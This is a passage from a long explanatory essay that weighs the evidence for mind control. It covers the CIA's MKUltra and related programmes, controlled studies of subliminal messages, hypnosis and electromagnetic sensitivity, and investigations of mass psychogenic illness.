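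Robert Williams, who had just taken charge of ARTICHOKE at the Office of Scientific Intelligence, a separate part of the agency, gave a very different account that year. He told his superior that planned field tests had not happened. The project's leaders lacked confidence "in the techniques presently available" and had found nothing that offered significant advantages. Williams blamed the shortage of doctors willing to take part.

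Both memos could be honest accounts. The Security Office's men had questioned two suspects and got answers, and one suspect apparently forgot the interrogation. Williams wanted techniques that officers could rely on, and two interrogations with no comparison could not show that a technique was reliable. A frightened man might have talked without the drugs, and a suspected double agent has good reason to claim that he remembers nothing. The people who declared success had also done the interrogating, while their office and Williams's were passing control of ARTICHOKE back and forth. Williams was asking for more medical staff, which gave him a motive to complain, but he was also admitting that his own new project had achieved little.

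Even subjects who talked could be unreliable. Morse Allen, who led the early BLUEBIRD work, recorded a colleague's warning that people under hypnosis give information but mix it with fantasy and even hallucination. A truth drug with the same flaw would be of little use, because the interrogator would have to check every statement by other means.

A third report, from March 1954, is equally hard to interpret. An ARTICHOKE team told one of the CIA's own agents that it was treating him for influenza, gave him "massive" doses of drugs and held him for about twelve hours, including 90 minutes of direct questioning. Consultants who reviewed the case thought the results "apparently justified the measures taken", but they were judging whether the interrogation had been worth the medical risk. The team wanted to check the man's loyalty and past reports, not to make him do anything afterwards.

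### What the experiments did to people

CIA scientists had the highest hopes for LSD, which they thought might be the truth drug they were looking for. They also wanted substances that would cause amnesia, promote illogical thinking, make hypnosis easier or change someone's personality. Carl Pfeiffer, a pharmacologist at Emory University, gave LSD and other drugs to federal prisoners in Atlanta and to teenagers in a New Jersey detention centre to induce psychotic states. At a hospital for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, Harris Isbell offered inmates drugs in return for taking part in experiments. The historian Stephen Kinzer, Gottlieb's biographer, told Congress that one group of black prisoners there, whose fate is unknown, received double, triple and quadruple doses of LSD every day for 77 days.

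LSD reliably disrupted people, causing hallucinations, confusion and bizarre behaviour, but an operator could not steer these effects. By 1979 Gottlieb was listing "provoking erratic behavior" among the drug's intended uses, which is a much weaker effect than controlling a person's will.

From 1955 the CIA also ran a programme that tested drugs on Americans without their consent, because Gottlieb's staff believed that laboratory subjects would not react as targets in the field would. George White, a federal narcotics agent, had already agreed to work for Gottlieb. Posing as a bohemian artist called Morgan Hall, he lured people to safehouses in New York and San Francisco and slipped them LSD. Gottlieb later estimated that there were about 40 such tests, with follow-up "when practical". He had excused White from providing receipts or an exact account of his spending.

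This was nearly worthless as research. According to Kinzer, White was a drug officer who drank cocktails while he watched from behind a one-way mirror in San Francisco, and nobody present had any scientific training. There was no comparison group, so White could not know what his victims would have done sober. He would have missed a modest effect on what people revealed.

The best-known victim was Frank Olson, a specialist in airborne germ weapons in an Army unit that worked with the CIA. In November 1953 Gottlieb's staff spiked the drinks of Olson and several other colleagues at a retreat in Maryland. Ten days later Olson fell ten storeys from a New York hotel room he was sharing with Gottlieb's deputy, Robert Lashbrook. Officials ruled his death a suicide, and a later inquiry found that the drugging had contributed to it.

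Olson's family and others have long doubted the official account. Kinzer says that Olson had announced that he intended to quit and that evidence suggests he may not have killed himself. Tom O'Neill, an investigative journalist, told Congress that Olson was murdered. The case matters greatly for judging the CIA's conduct, but it adds little to the evidence for mind control, whether Olson died because the drug deranged him in a way nobody had planned or because the CIA killed him to silence him.

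The most systematic attempt to rebuild a mind took place in Montreal, where Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist at McGill University's Allan Memorial Institute, received CIA money through Wolff's foundation. His patients had come for ordinary psychiatric treatment. He first tried to wipe out their existing habits of thought with prolonged drugged sleep and repeated electric shocks, a process he called "depatterning". Then, in "psychic driving", he played recorded messages to drugged patients over and over for weeks or months.

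Cameron had total control of his patients' surroundings and almost unlimited time, advantages that no advertiser or interrogator could match. According to Kinzer, Gottlieb also believed that one must destroy the old mind before implanting a new one. Cameron did a good deal of the destruction. The surviving accounts describe damaged patients, but none who left with a new personality that Cameron had designed. One of the damaged patients, Velma Orlikow, sued the CIA, and the Canadian government has since tried to trace and compensate the victims.

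### What insiders concluded

In 1963 John Earman, the CIA's inspector general, reviewed MKUltra for the director. He wrote that by 1960 nobody knew of a working truth serum or knockout pill, or of a drug that would make someone fall in love or agree to become an agent. But he credited the staff with "real progress" in using drugs to support interrogation. Earman wrote in secret, fourteen years before Congress held hearings on the programme, so he had no public to reassure. He wanted to end the tests on unwitting Americans, which may have inclined him to find them useless, but a single working truth drug would have undermined his argument.

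Gottlieb and Richard Helms, then head of covert operations, argued at a meeting that the CIA should keep testing drugs on unwitting people. Others replied that if the agency needed the tests "to operationally prove out these drugs", the director would have to decide. So after ten years, even their supporters had not proved that the drugs worked in operations. The director put off the decision and froze the tests, and officials who checked in 1975 found no record that anyone had lifted the freeze.

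As the main phase of the work ended, Gottlieb conceded that it had failed and that there was no such thing as mind control, according to *Testimony of Stephen Kinzer to the Task Force* (Kinzer, 2026). He was more evasive under oath in a 1983 deposition in Orlikow's case, where he objected to the idea that "this whole program wanted to create a Manchurian Candidate", meaning an unwitting assassin like the one in Richard Condon's 1959 novel. "The program never did that," he said, and he called the idea a fiction of Marks's.

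Gottlieb denied seeking mind control as well as achieving it. The BLUEBIRD questions about crashing aeroplanes make the first denial hard to believe, at least for the CIA as a whole. He was also testifying in a lawsuit over the harm the research had done, and repeatedly said he could not remember Cameron's work. In 1963 he was still asking for more tests, which is better evidence than his testimony twenty years later.

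### The burned files

Helms, who became director in 1966, ordered Gottlieb to destroy the MKUltra records in January 1973, shortly before leaving office. He reportedly said, "Let's let this die with us" (National Security Archive, 2026). Gottlieb delivered the order to the records centre in person, and the centre's head protested in writing. Four people spent a day destroying 152 files, according to Representative Anna Paulina Luna in Rev's *MKUltra Congressional Hearing*. Seven boxes of financial records survived because someone had misfiled them, and an archivist found them in 1977. Earman's report and many BLUEBIRD and ARTICHOKE papers also survived.

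Helms had reason to burn the files whether or not the experiments had worked, because the files recorded crimes, including the drugging of people who had not consented. The burning was therefore about as likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and it should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the experiments worked.

The gap in the records equally weakens the argument that MKUltra failed. Financial records show whom the CIA paid and for what, but seldom what those people discovered, so the lack of a recorded success is weak evidence that there was none. Earman complained that Gottlieb's division deliberately wrote down as little as possible. He found only two people there with full knowledge of the programme, and they could have kept a result from him.

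The case that MKUltra failed therefore has to rest on other evidence: Earman's findings, Williams's doubts, the request for more tests, and the absence of any known operation that used a working technique. Together they make it unlikely that the CIA had a dependable method of control, since field officers all over the world would have found one useful, and its use would have left traces in many offices besides Gottlieb's. This evidence does much less to rule out a smaller success, such as an experiment that worked on a few subjects and whose only report was burned.

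### The case that something worked

O'Neill believes he has found a success of this kind. He presented it on 30 June 2026 to the House Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets, which Luna chairs. Truthdig's *Millennial MAGA Meets MKULTRA* (2026) describes the hearings as the first in Congress on the subject in 49 years. O'Neill's evidence concerns Louis Jolyon West, a psychiatrist who insisted until his death in 1999 that he had never worked for MKUltra. In West's papers at the University of California, Los Angeles, O'Neill found letters from West to Gottlieb, who used the alias Sherman Grifford.

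In June 1953, while West was chief psychiatrist at an Air Force hospital in Texas, he proposed using drugs and hypnosis on unwilling subjects, including airmen, prisoners and patients. He hoped to extract information, implant false information and "alter the ideas and attitudes of formerly loyal individuals". *Statement for the Record* (O'Neill, 2026) quotes his claim, in a report three years later, that it was "feasible to take the memory of a definite event" and, by hypnotic suggestion, replace it with the memory of a fictional one. The subject would not know that anything had changed.

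The version the CIA gave Congress in 1977 had the same title and cover page, but a four-page summary had replaced West's fourteen-page report. The summary omitted the claim about memories and stated that the effects of LSD and similar drugs on dissociative states, such as trances and amnesia, had "never been studied". If O'Neill's account of the two versions is right, someone misled Congress about what West had done.

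That is a serious finding, but it leaves open whether West's technique worked. The CIA had good reason to hide experiments on unwitting people even if every experiment had failed. The claim comes from a contractor reporting to the agency that paid him, and O'Neill cites no independent test. O'Neill also says West lied about this work for his entire career, which is a reason to doubt his laboratory reports. In the same document, West wrote that people who had taken LSD, the CIA's favourite drug, were harder to hypnotise.

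West may still have succeeded with some subjects. Psychologists have since used suggestion to give some volunteers false memories without drugs or a trance. Persuading a cooperative person that one event happened differently would be a real influence on belief, but a much smaller one than changing his loyalties. Making him act on those loyalties would go further still, and later experiments on hypnotic compulsion examined that more directly.

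O'Neill also hints that West was connected to two killers. Jimmy Shaver, an airman who had been a patient at West's base hospital, murdered a small girl in 1954 and seemed to be in a trance when searchers met him. Charles Manson, whose followers killed strangers on his orders in 1969, had visited a San Francisco clinic in 1967, when West was recruiting subjects there. O'Neill admits that he never established that West and Manson met, and he cites no record that West had experimented on Shaver before the murder. When a congressman asked whether the programme had continued, O'Neill said he imagined that its techniques were in use but had "no evidence" of it.

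A stronger argument that the research produced something usable rests on KUBARK, an interrogation manual the CIA wrote in 1963. It cited MKUltra techniques and drew on a decade of psychological research into isolation, fear and pain. Interrogators used it in Vietnam, and later anti-communist dictatorships used it in Latin America. Kinzer argues that the CIA's experiments "contributed decisively" to methods that Americans and their allies later used in Afghanistan, Iraq and Guantanamo Bay. On this view, MKUltra taught the CIA a great deal about breaking prisoners' resistance, although it didn't find a truth drug.

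MKUltra research probably did contribute to the CIA's manual for questioning captives, and this is the most damaging thing the programme left behind. The manual's methods disrupt prisoners, but an interrogator who uses them still relies on threats, exhaustion and dependence to get what he wants. The prisoner knows that he is in a cell and who is questioning him. North Korean interrogators had used cruder versions without any CIA research, and about half of the airmen refused to confess. Gottlieb had wanted to influence people without their noticing, and the manual did not provide a way to do that.

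The hearing added little new evidence. A 1952 memo suggesting that the CIA might hide drugs in vaccinations, beer and Coca-Cola had caught Luna's attention, and the National Security Archive had predicted that the hearing would become a platform for fears about vaccines. Members did spend much of their time on COVID-19, as the Washington Examiner's *MKUltra hearing turns into intense grilling of NIH researcher* reported. Luna also announced that the CIA was declassifying newly found MKUltra papers, but she said they concerned a forgery programme.

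Kinzer told the task force that Gottlieb may have been right that mind control was a myth, but perhaps "only at that time", because computing, neuroscience and artificial intelligence have advanced enormously since 1963. He offered no evidence that any agency now has a tool for mind control. Still, Gottlieb's researchers worked with drugs, electric shocks, hypnosis and tape recordings, so their failures are weaker evidence about whether a machine that can hold a conversation could control minds.

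## Controlled experiments on hidden messages, hypnosis and faked exposure

George White had no comparison group when he drugged strangers in his safehouses. The researchers who tested hidden messages, hypnosis and electromagnetic fields used much milder methods and compared people who got the real treatment with people who got a different one or a convincing fake. More than once, these comparisons showed that the obvious conclusion was wrong.

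### How a subliminal experiment works

In a typical subliminal experiment, a word or picture called the prime appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. A mask, such as a row of random letters, immediately replaces it and cuts short the viewer's conscious processing. The viewer then does something measurable, such as naming a colour or choosing a drink. Other viewers do the same with a neutral prime, and the experimenter compares the two groups' responses.

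The experimenter also has to check that nobody saw the prime. This is hard because a viewer who reports seeing nothing may still do well when made to guess. National Academies Press' *Subliminal Self-Help*, a chapter by an American expert committee, describes a 1984 experiment in which the psychologists Cheesman and Merikle measured both what viewers reported seeing and how well they guessed. They flashed the name of a colour, then a mask, then a patch of colour that viewers had to name as fast as they could. People name a blue patch faster after the word "blue" than after the word "green". In a separate test, viewers had to pick which of four colour words had appeared, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

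| Time from word to mask | What viewers reported | Correct picks among four words | Time saved by a matching word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 milliseconds | Saw the word clearly | 100% | About 95 milliseconds |
| 56 milliseconds on average | Saw nothing | 66% | About 40 milliseconds |
| 30 milliseconds on average | Saw nothing | About 25% | Less than 10 milliseconds |

When a word was shown for 56 milliseconds, viewers insisted that they could not see it, yet they picked the right word two times in three and named the colour faster when the word matched it. At 30 milliseconds, when their guesses were no better than chance, the gain in speed almost disappeared. Merikle concluded that subliminal perception is perception without confidence. Viewers take in enough of the word to guess well but don't realise they have. These results can be explained without assuming that unconscious perception is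 more sensitive than conscious perception.

The effect of a hidden word can be very brief. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, found that a hidden word changed how people judged the meaning of a second word only if the second followed within about 100 milliseconds. They detected no effect of the hidden word on the next trial, and an effect this brief would end before a cinema-goer could buy popcorn.

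Some subliminal effects last longer. *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion* (Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski, 1999) describes a 1980 study that flashed irregular shapes for one millisecond, five times each. Viewers later saw each shape beside a new one. They could not tell which they had seen before, but they preferred the old shape 60 per cent of the time. The flashes influenced what viewers liked, though the viewers had no earlier opinion of the shapes and nothing to lose by picking either.

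### Hidden messages and what people buy

An advertiser needs people to choose the product, which is harder to achieve than a faster reaction or a slight preference. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, combined 23 results from nine articles that had measured some kind of choice. He expressed each result as an effect size, d, which is the exposed group's average score minus the comparison group's, divided by the typical spread of scores. He then averaged these, giving larger experiments more weight.

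The average was 0.0045, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about -0.06 to 0.07. In other words, he could not distinguish it from zero. But the results differed from one another more than chance would explain, so Trappey removed two that stood out. Both came from a study of sexual images hidden in advertisements, where people had liked the beer and cheese advertisements less with the images in them. Without these two results, the average rose to 0.1173. He converted that to a correlation, r, as follows:

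r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.1173 / 2.0034 = 0.0585

Squaring the correlation gives 0.0034, so exposure to the hidden message accounted for about 0.34 per cent of the variation in what people chose. If half of all the people in an experiment picked the product, a correlation of 0.0585 would mean that about 53 in 100 of those who received the message picked it, compared with 47 in 100 of those who did not receive it.

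Even the figure of 53 against 47 depends on leaving out the two most negative results. Trappey marks one experiment with 355 people as significant support for subliminal advertising, but records its effect as -0.2942. If the minus sign is a mistake, correcting it would raise the average of all 23 results to about 0.06, and the average without the two outliers to about 0.2, or roughly 55 against 45. The data were also more limited than the total sample of 3,565 suggests, because ten results apparently came from the same 106 people and four from the same 425. The set mixed flashed words with pictures airbrushed into magazine pages. The effect is small on any of these readings, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

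Some positive results have also failed to replicate. Del Hawkins reported in 1970 that subliminal messages worked in conditions resembling advertising, and other writers widely cited the result. He and Sharon Beatty repeated the work in 1989 but did not find the effect, and the original claim was withdrawn, according to *Advertising, Subliminal*.

The best-known later success came from the Netherlands in 2006. Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus reasoned that a hidden brand name might work on people who already wanted what the brand offered. They gave 61 students a letter-counting task on a computer that flashed either "Lipton Ice" or a meaningless string of similar letters for 23 milliseconds at a time. The students then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. Those who were shown the brand name chose the iced tea more often, chiefly if they were thirsty. In a second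 experiment, the researchers made some of the 105 participants thirsty with a salty sweet and found the same pattern.

Members of the same group reported in 2011 that the effect appeared only among thirsty people who did not habitually drink the brand. So the message seems to have tipped a choice between two drinks for people who already wanted one. The students also sat close to a screen, concentrated on it and chose within minutes. Advertisers can rarely count on these conditions, and a person who wants to resist the message can still pick the water.

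### The argument over small effects

Pratkanis, the harshest critic of this research, collected more than 200 academic papers on subliminal processes and found no clear evidence in any of them that hidden messages change behaviour. Many of the studies found no effect. He argued that the rest either could not be repeated or had serious faults, such as missing comparison groups, selective reporting, or messages that people could see. He accepted that people perceive some things without knowing it, but denied that this leads them to act.

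Epley and colleagues replied that this left readers with an incomplete picture. They agreed that self-help tapes, backward messages and words hidden in ice cubes do nothing, but pointed to laboratory experiments with flashes and masks in which hidden images had changed people's judgements of themselves and others. In one study, psychology students rated their own research ideas lower after being shown their supervisor's scowling face too briefly to notice it. A few experiments seemed to show changes in behaviour too. In one, a computer flashed photographs of black or white faces at white participants, then displayed a false notice that their work had been lost. Judges who watched recordings of the participants rated those shown black faces as more hostile.

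In *Is subliminal persuasion a myth?* (2007), a textbook printed the two articles as opposing answers, but their positions were closer than that suggests. Epley and colleagues defended the possibility of subliminal influence, while Pratkanis denied that anyone had demonstrated it. Epley and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet investigated how large the effects on behaviour were or how widely they applied, and they offered no conclusion about advertising.

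Their case has since lost some support. They had introduced unconscious influence with a 1996 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, in which students who unscrambled sentences containing words such as "old" and "retired" walked away more slowly. The words were visible, so this was not subliminal, but the students apparently didn't notice the theme. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in Brussels repeated the test with 120 people and timed them with infrared sensors instead of a person holding a stopwatch. The words made no difference to walking speed. In a further experiment, they told some experimenters to expect slow walkers and others to expect fast ones. The words slowed people only when the experimenters expected slow walkers.

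That result suggests that the experimenters had influenced the walkers, or their own stopwatches, without meaning to. Other attempts to repeat behavioural priming have also failed. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues failed twice to reproduce a finding that words about achievement make people do better on a task. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues still found a modest average effect across 133 studies of words and behaviour, but an average of published studies will be too high if researchers mostly publish their successes. The faster colour-naming that Cheesman and Merikle measured is much better supported than any claim that hidden words make people hostile or slow.

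### Self-help tapes with the wrong labels

Makers of subliminal self-help tapes claimed that inaudible sentences, played beneath music or ocean waves, would change listeners' habits. One Michigan company's catalogue offered more than 100 programmes, including ones to cure acne, improve bowling and restore hearing.

Anthony Greenwald, Pratkanis and two colleagues tested tapes of this kind in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991). They recruited 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem, and gave them commercial tapes made for one purpose or the other. But they had switched some of the labels, so a person who thought she was improving her memory might be listening to the self-esteem tape. Her self-esteem would rise if the hidden messages worked, but any change would be in her memory if only her expectations mattered.

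After a month of use, neither kind of tape had produced the effect its maker claimed. Everyone's scores rose somewhat on both memory and self-esteem. The researchers attributed this to a general placebo effect, although having taken similar tests before may also have helped. More than a third of the listeners, and about half in the first of the three studies, believed they had improved in the area named on the label.

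Listeners who believed they had a memory tape were about equally likely to report a better memory whether the tape was for memory or self-esteem, so a satisfied customer's report is almost no evidence that the tape works.

Merikle found a simpler reason for the failure. He examined about 40 spectrograms (pictures of the frequencies in a recording) from tapes made by four companies and saw no sign of speech. Even after repeated attempts, his volunteers could not tell a tape with messages from an identical one without them. National Academies Press points out that very faint speech might not show on a spectrogram, but a message that listeners can't detect even by guessing does not meet the minimum condition for subliminal perception. The trials are therefore strong evidence that the tapes on sale don't work, but weaker evidence that a better-made tape wouldn't.

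### Backward messages and the Judas Priest trial

In the early 1980s, American and Canadian preachers warned that rock bands, or Satan, had hidden backward messages in rock records. They claimed that listeners would decode the messages unconsciously and be led to drugs and sex. Arkansas legislators passed a bill requiring warning labels, but the state senate defeated it when it came back for review.

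In 1985, Vokey and his colleague Don Read, at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, tested what 65 students could tell from speech played backwards. The students distinguished men's voices from women's with 98.9 per cent accuracy. But when asked whether the same recordings were questions or statements, they scored 52.1 per cent, no better than guessing. They also sorted backward sentences into five categories (nursery rhymes, Christian, satanic, pornographic and advertising messages) and were right 19.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

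In each of these tasks, the students made a judgement that a sentence's meaning could have guided, even if they didn't know what the sentence meant. A sceptic could object that an unconscious message might affect behaviour without improving anyone's guesses. Vokey and Read therefore played backward sentences such as "A saxophone is a reed instrument" and then gave a spelling test. Earlier work had shown that people who hear such a sentence forwards are more likely to write "reed" than "read", even if they have forgotten hearing the word. The backward sentences had no such effect.

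On two tasks the students did slightly worse than chance. In one, they judged whether two backward sentences meant the same thing and were right only 44.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because the matching sentences used different grammar and so sounded different. These scores don't support the preachers' theory, which requires listeners to absorb the right message.

Vokey and Read also explained that the preachers' audiences heard Satan because the preachers always announced the message before playing the record. They played Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky* backwards until they noticed sounds resembling "I saw Satan" and "Saw a girl with a weasel in her mouth". When they told students what to listen for, most heard the phrases. About four in five of those who heard one particular phrase said they had not noticed it before, although they had already listened to the passage several times.

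In 1990, a court in Reno, Nevada, heard a lawsuit over an alleged hidden message in a song by the British heavy metal band Judas Priest. Two young men, Raymond Belknap and James Vance, had shot themselves in 1985 after listening to the band. Belknap died, and Vance died three years later. Their families sued the band and CBS Records, claiming that the song "Better by You, Better than Me" contained the hidden words "do it". The words were supposedly recorded forwards, so Vokey and Read's experiments did not test them directly.

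The judge, Jerry Carr Whitehead, had already ruled that freedom of speech does not protect subliminal messages, since a listener who cannot notice a message cannot answer it. He then found that the words were on the recording, but only by accident. University of Michigan's *Are subliminal messages legal?* quotes his finding that the research did not establish that subliminal stimuli "may precipitate conduct of this magnitude". The strongest evidence at the trial showed no effects beyond anxiety, distress or tension. The band won, but CBS had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the defence, according to Los Angeles Times' *Judas Priest Verdict Offers Small Comfort to Music Industry* (1990).

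Such a verdict means only that the families had not proved their case. But their evidence fell far short of what a claim of mind control requires. Anyone making that claim would have to show that two words can make a listener do something as drastic as shoot himself, and laboratories were struggling to show that a hidden message could get people to buy a drink.

### Whether hypnosis can compel a harmful act

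Hypnosis looks like a better candidate for control, because the hypnotist can give detailed orders to a chosen person. In 1954 Morse Allen, who had led the early BLUEBIRD work, tried it on CIA secretaries. According to John Marks's history, Allen put one woman into a trance and told a second, also hypnotised, to try to wake her and, if that failed, to kill her in a rage. The second woman, who disliked guns, picked up a pistol that Allen had secretly unloaded and pulled the trigger. Afterwards she seemed to remember nothing.

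Even Allen was unimpressed by this result, though it seemed to be what the CIA wanted. He thought he had shown only that an impressionable young volunteer would obey a legitimate authority in a situation she may have sensed would not end badly. To find out whether the trance had any effect, he would have had to give the same order to a secretary who had not been hypnotized.

Martin Orne and Frederick Evans made that comparison in Sydney in 1965. Earlier researchers had reported that people under hypnosis would reach for a dangerous snake or throw acid at someone. Orne and Evans asked volunteers to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of a dish of strong acid with their bare fingers, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. An unseen sheet of glass protected the volunteers from the snake, and the experimenters secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before anyone threw it.

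Five of the six deeply hypnotised volunteers did all three things, but so did all six unhypnotised volunteers whom Orne and Evans had told to pretend to be hypnotised. The hypnotist did not know who was pretending. Most of a further group, who were awake and not pretending, also took the coin and threw the acid when the experimenter pressed them firmly. Without these comparison groups, the first result would have looked like strong evidence that hypnosis can compel people to harm themselves and others.

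Since people obeyed at least as readily without hypnosis, their obedience under hypnosis is not evidence of its power. Volunteers said afterwards that they had trusted the experimenters not to let anyone come to harm, and they were right. University staff who were not taking part in an experiment all refused the same requests.

The groups were small, and the experiment does not prove that hypnosis can never make a person do harm. A proper test would need a volunteer who truly believed that the acid would blind someone. No responsible laboratory can arrange that, because volunteers rely in part on the laboratory to keep people safe. The pretenders threw what they had just seen was acid when a respectable man in a university room got them to do it, without any special technique. Anyone who attributes obedience to a trance, a drug or a machine first has to work out how much of it is ordinary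 deference.

### Real and sham electromagnetic fields

Some people believe that mobile phones, power lines or wireless networks make them ill. They report headaches, tiredness, dizziness and burning skin, and some give up jobs or move house. This is a disruption claim, and experimenters can easily switch the supposed cause on and off, unlike the alleged weapon in Havana.

In 2006 James Rubin and colleagues at King's College London tested 60 people who said that mobile phone signals gave them headaches, along with 60 people who reported no such problem. In each of three sessions, the volunteers wore a device by the ear for 50 minutes. It gave off an ordinary pulsed phone signal, a steady signal without pulses, or no signal. Neither the volunteers nor the staff with them knew which. The sensitive volunteers developed headaches and other symptoms, but these were no worse with a real signal than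 with no signal.

The volunteers also said whether they thought a signal was on. In the sensitive group, 60 per cent thought so when the device gave off the pulsed signal, and 63 per cent when it gave off nothing. The likelihood ratio is about 0.95 (60 ÷ 63), so a volunteer's belief that she could feel the signal was no evidence that it was there.

Rubin's reviews show that this was the usual result. In 2005 he, Jayati Das Munshi and Simon Wessely gathered 31 blind experiments with 725 sensitive people. Twenty-four of the experiments found no sign that the volunteers could detect or react to the fields. The other seven did report an effect, but the same researchers could not repeat two of these results, three looked like statistical accidents, and the last two contradicted each other. An update in 2010 brought the total to 46 experiments and 1,175 people without changing the conclusion.

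The volunteers' headaches were real. The most likely explanation is the nocebo effect, in which a person who expects harm develops real symptoms. Expecting harm can make people tense and draw their attention to small aches they would otherwise have ignored. In 2013 Michael Witthöft and Rubin showed that warnings can help to produce the effect. They had 147 people watch either a television report on the dangers of wireless networks or an unrelated film, and then told them they would spend 15 minutes near a new kind of wireless signal. There was no signal, but more than half reported symptoms that they blamed on it. Among people who were already anxious, those who had seen the report suffered more than those who had seen the unrelated film.

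Campaigners object that laboratories are stressful, and that real sensitivity may take days to build up or may occur only at certain frequencies. Short trials cannot exclude a slow effect. But many of the volunteers had said they reacted within minutes to an ordinary phone, and the trials are decisive on that claim. In some studies, the researchers first checked that volunteers felt ill when they knew the signal was on. Once the volunteers no longer knew, the difference between their reactions to real and sham exposure disappeared.

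The trials are less informative about Havana syndrome. Their volunteers received signals about as strong as those from a phone or a mast, while a weapon might deliver much stronger pulses, and strong enough microwaves undoubtedly injure people. The trials therefore cannot rule out such a weapon. They do show that a person can feel sudden pain and sincerely attribute it to an invisible beam when no beam exists, so an investigator needs measurements or medical signs that do not depend on what the patient believes.

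## Outbreak investigations and mass psychogenic illness

When a hundred people fall ill in a school, investigators usually arrive after the supposed exposure has ended, so they can't switch it on and off as an experimenter can with a phone signal. They have to work backwards from who fell ill, where and when. Sometimes they conclude that the cause was mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group by belief and observation, without a physical agent that accounts for them. According to the UK Health Protection Agency's *Mass psychogenic illness and how to respond* (2009), people once blamed witchcraft or possession for such outbreaks and now often blame chemicals or radiation.

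The symptoms of mass psychogenic illness are real. A frightened person who breathes too fast loses carbon dioxide from the blood, which causes dizziness, tingling fingers and a tight chest, whether or not there was anything to fear. *Predictors of mass psychogenic illness in a junior secondary school*, a study from Botswana, distinguishes these symptoms from malingering because patients cannot turn them on or off at will.

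### How investigators reach the diagnosis

On 12 November 1998, a teacher at a high school in McMinnville, Tennessee, noticed a smell like petrol in her classroom. She soon had a headache, nausea and trouble breathing, and several of her students felt ill too. The school sounded the fire alarm, and students and staff watched as ambulances took some of the sick away. That day 100 people went to the local emergency room, and doctors kept 38 of them overnight. Five days later, after the school had reopened, another 71 people went there.

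Jones, Craig and colleagues (2000), in *Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School*, based their diagnosis on several kinds of evidence. The illness came on suddenly and usually passed quickly once people left the building or breathed oxygen, and all the patients kept overnight went home the next morning.

The locations where people fell ill also did not fit any plausible path for a gas. People in the first group fell ill in at least 49 places, including 36 classrooms served by several independent ventilation systems. Four fell ill at home, and two while visiting friends in hospital. The group used more than 30 different words to describe the smell.

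A month later, the investigators surveyed 284 students and found that illness was linked to what they had seen and known. Of those who had seen someone ill, 40 per cent had fallen ill themselves, compared with 16 per cent of those who had not. Among students who knew that a classmate was ill, the figure was 46 per cent, against 13 per cent of the rest. Falling ill may itself explain some of this difference, since a student who went to hospital would have seen other patients there. But where students had been before the alarm made no difference to whether they fell ill, which is hard to reconcile with a leak.

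Finally, the tests found no poison. Technicians took more than 220 air samples, starting on the first day, and laboratories checked the blood or urine of about 100 people for solvents, pesticides and mercury. Investigators also explored nearby caves. They found that several floor drains in the teacher's classroom had dried out and no longer kept gas from rising into the room. She may well have smelled something real, but a whiff of drain gas in one room would not explain illness in 35 other rooms.

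### A diagnosis by elimination

No blood test can identify a psychogenic outbreak, so the diagnosis depends partly on finding no other cause. Jones and colleagues concede that it is very difficult, if not impossible, to prove that no toxin escaped detection. Three senior health officials had suggested the psychogenic explanation before the full investigation began. They may have been right, but investigators who expect to find nothing may stop looking too soon.

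Science for the People's *Mass Psychogenic Illness* objects that inspectors often arrive after conditions have changed, and that a workplace can meet the legal limits and still make people ill. A negative test is stronger evidence against a leak if the test was likely to detect one. Suppose that prompt sampling would detect 90 leaks in 100 and never raise a false alarm. A clear result is then ten times as likely if there was no leak as if there was one. If the inspectors come the next day and would detect only 10 leaks in 100, a clear result is only about 1.1 times as likely without a leak as with one, so it is almost no evidence against a leak.

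Evidence from an outbreak can be hard to interpret. *An Investigation of Apparent Mass Psychogenic Illness in an Electronics Plant* (Colligan, Urtes et al., 1979) describes three waves of headache, dizziness and weakness that affected at least 80 women at a factory in the American Midwest. After the second wave, a consultant found a propane leak. The company repaired it and reopened the plant, but about 30 more women fell ill within hours, so propane was probably not the cause.

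Methanol is harder to dismiss. Four of six air samples taken near one tank exceeded the legal limit of 200 parts per million, with readings as high as 732. Yet later in the paper, Colligan and colleagues write that methanol never exceeded recommended safe levels. Many workers had compared the feeling to a "cheap drunk", which is roughly what breathing solvents would cause. But blood tests on 28 women from the third wave found no methanol. The psychogenic explanation is still more likely, but the paper's conclusion is firmer than its measurements support.

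Investigators can reduce the problem by setting criteria for a psychogenic outbreak beforehand. The Hospitalist describes a British study that used this approach for 280 randomly chosen chemical incidents. The criteria included an existing social connection between the people affected and symptoms that spread from person to person. The researchers judged that a substantial minority of the incidents could have been psychogenic.

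### Seattle's windscreens

A false alarm can spread without anyone falling ill. In March 1954, Seattle's newspapers reported that something was damaging car windscreens in a city 80 miles to the north. Over the next three weeks, reports came from places closer to Seattle, and on the evening of 14 April they began in Seattle itself. By the end of the next day, police had answered 242 calls about tiny pits in the glass of more than 3,000 vehicles. Drivers were also waving down patrolmen to show them the damage, according to Seattle Met's *What Pitted Seattle's Glass* (2020).

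People blamed vandals, sand fleas that had laid eggs in the glass, and fallout from US hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. The mayor asked President Eisenhower for help. Then the reports stopped almost as fast as they had begun. According to *Mass Delusions and Hysterias* (Bartholomew and Goode, 2000), police received 46 claims on 16 April, 10 on 17 April and none after that.

The pits were real, but most were probably old. Residents had begun looking at their windscreens instead of through them, as Bartholomew and Goode put it. Police found pits in the older cars on dealers' lots but not in the new ones, according to Improbable Research's *History of mystery pits* (2008). Fallout would have landed on both, whereas road grit chips only cars that have been driven. Many drivers also found black, sooty grains on the glass, which a University of Washington laboratory identified as particles from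 burning coal. These particles had been common in Seattle for years and could not pit a windscreen.

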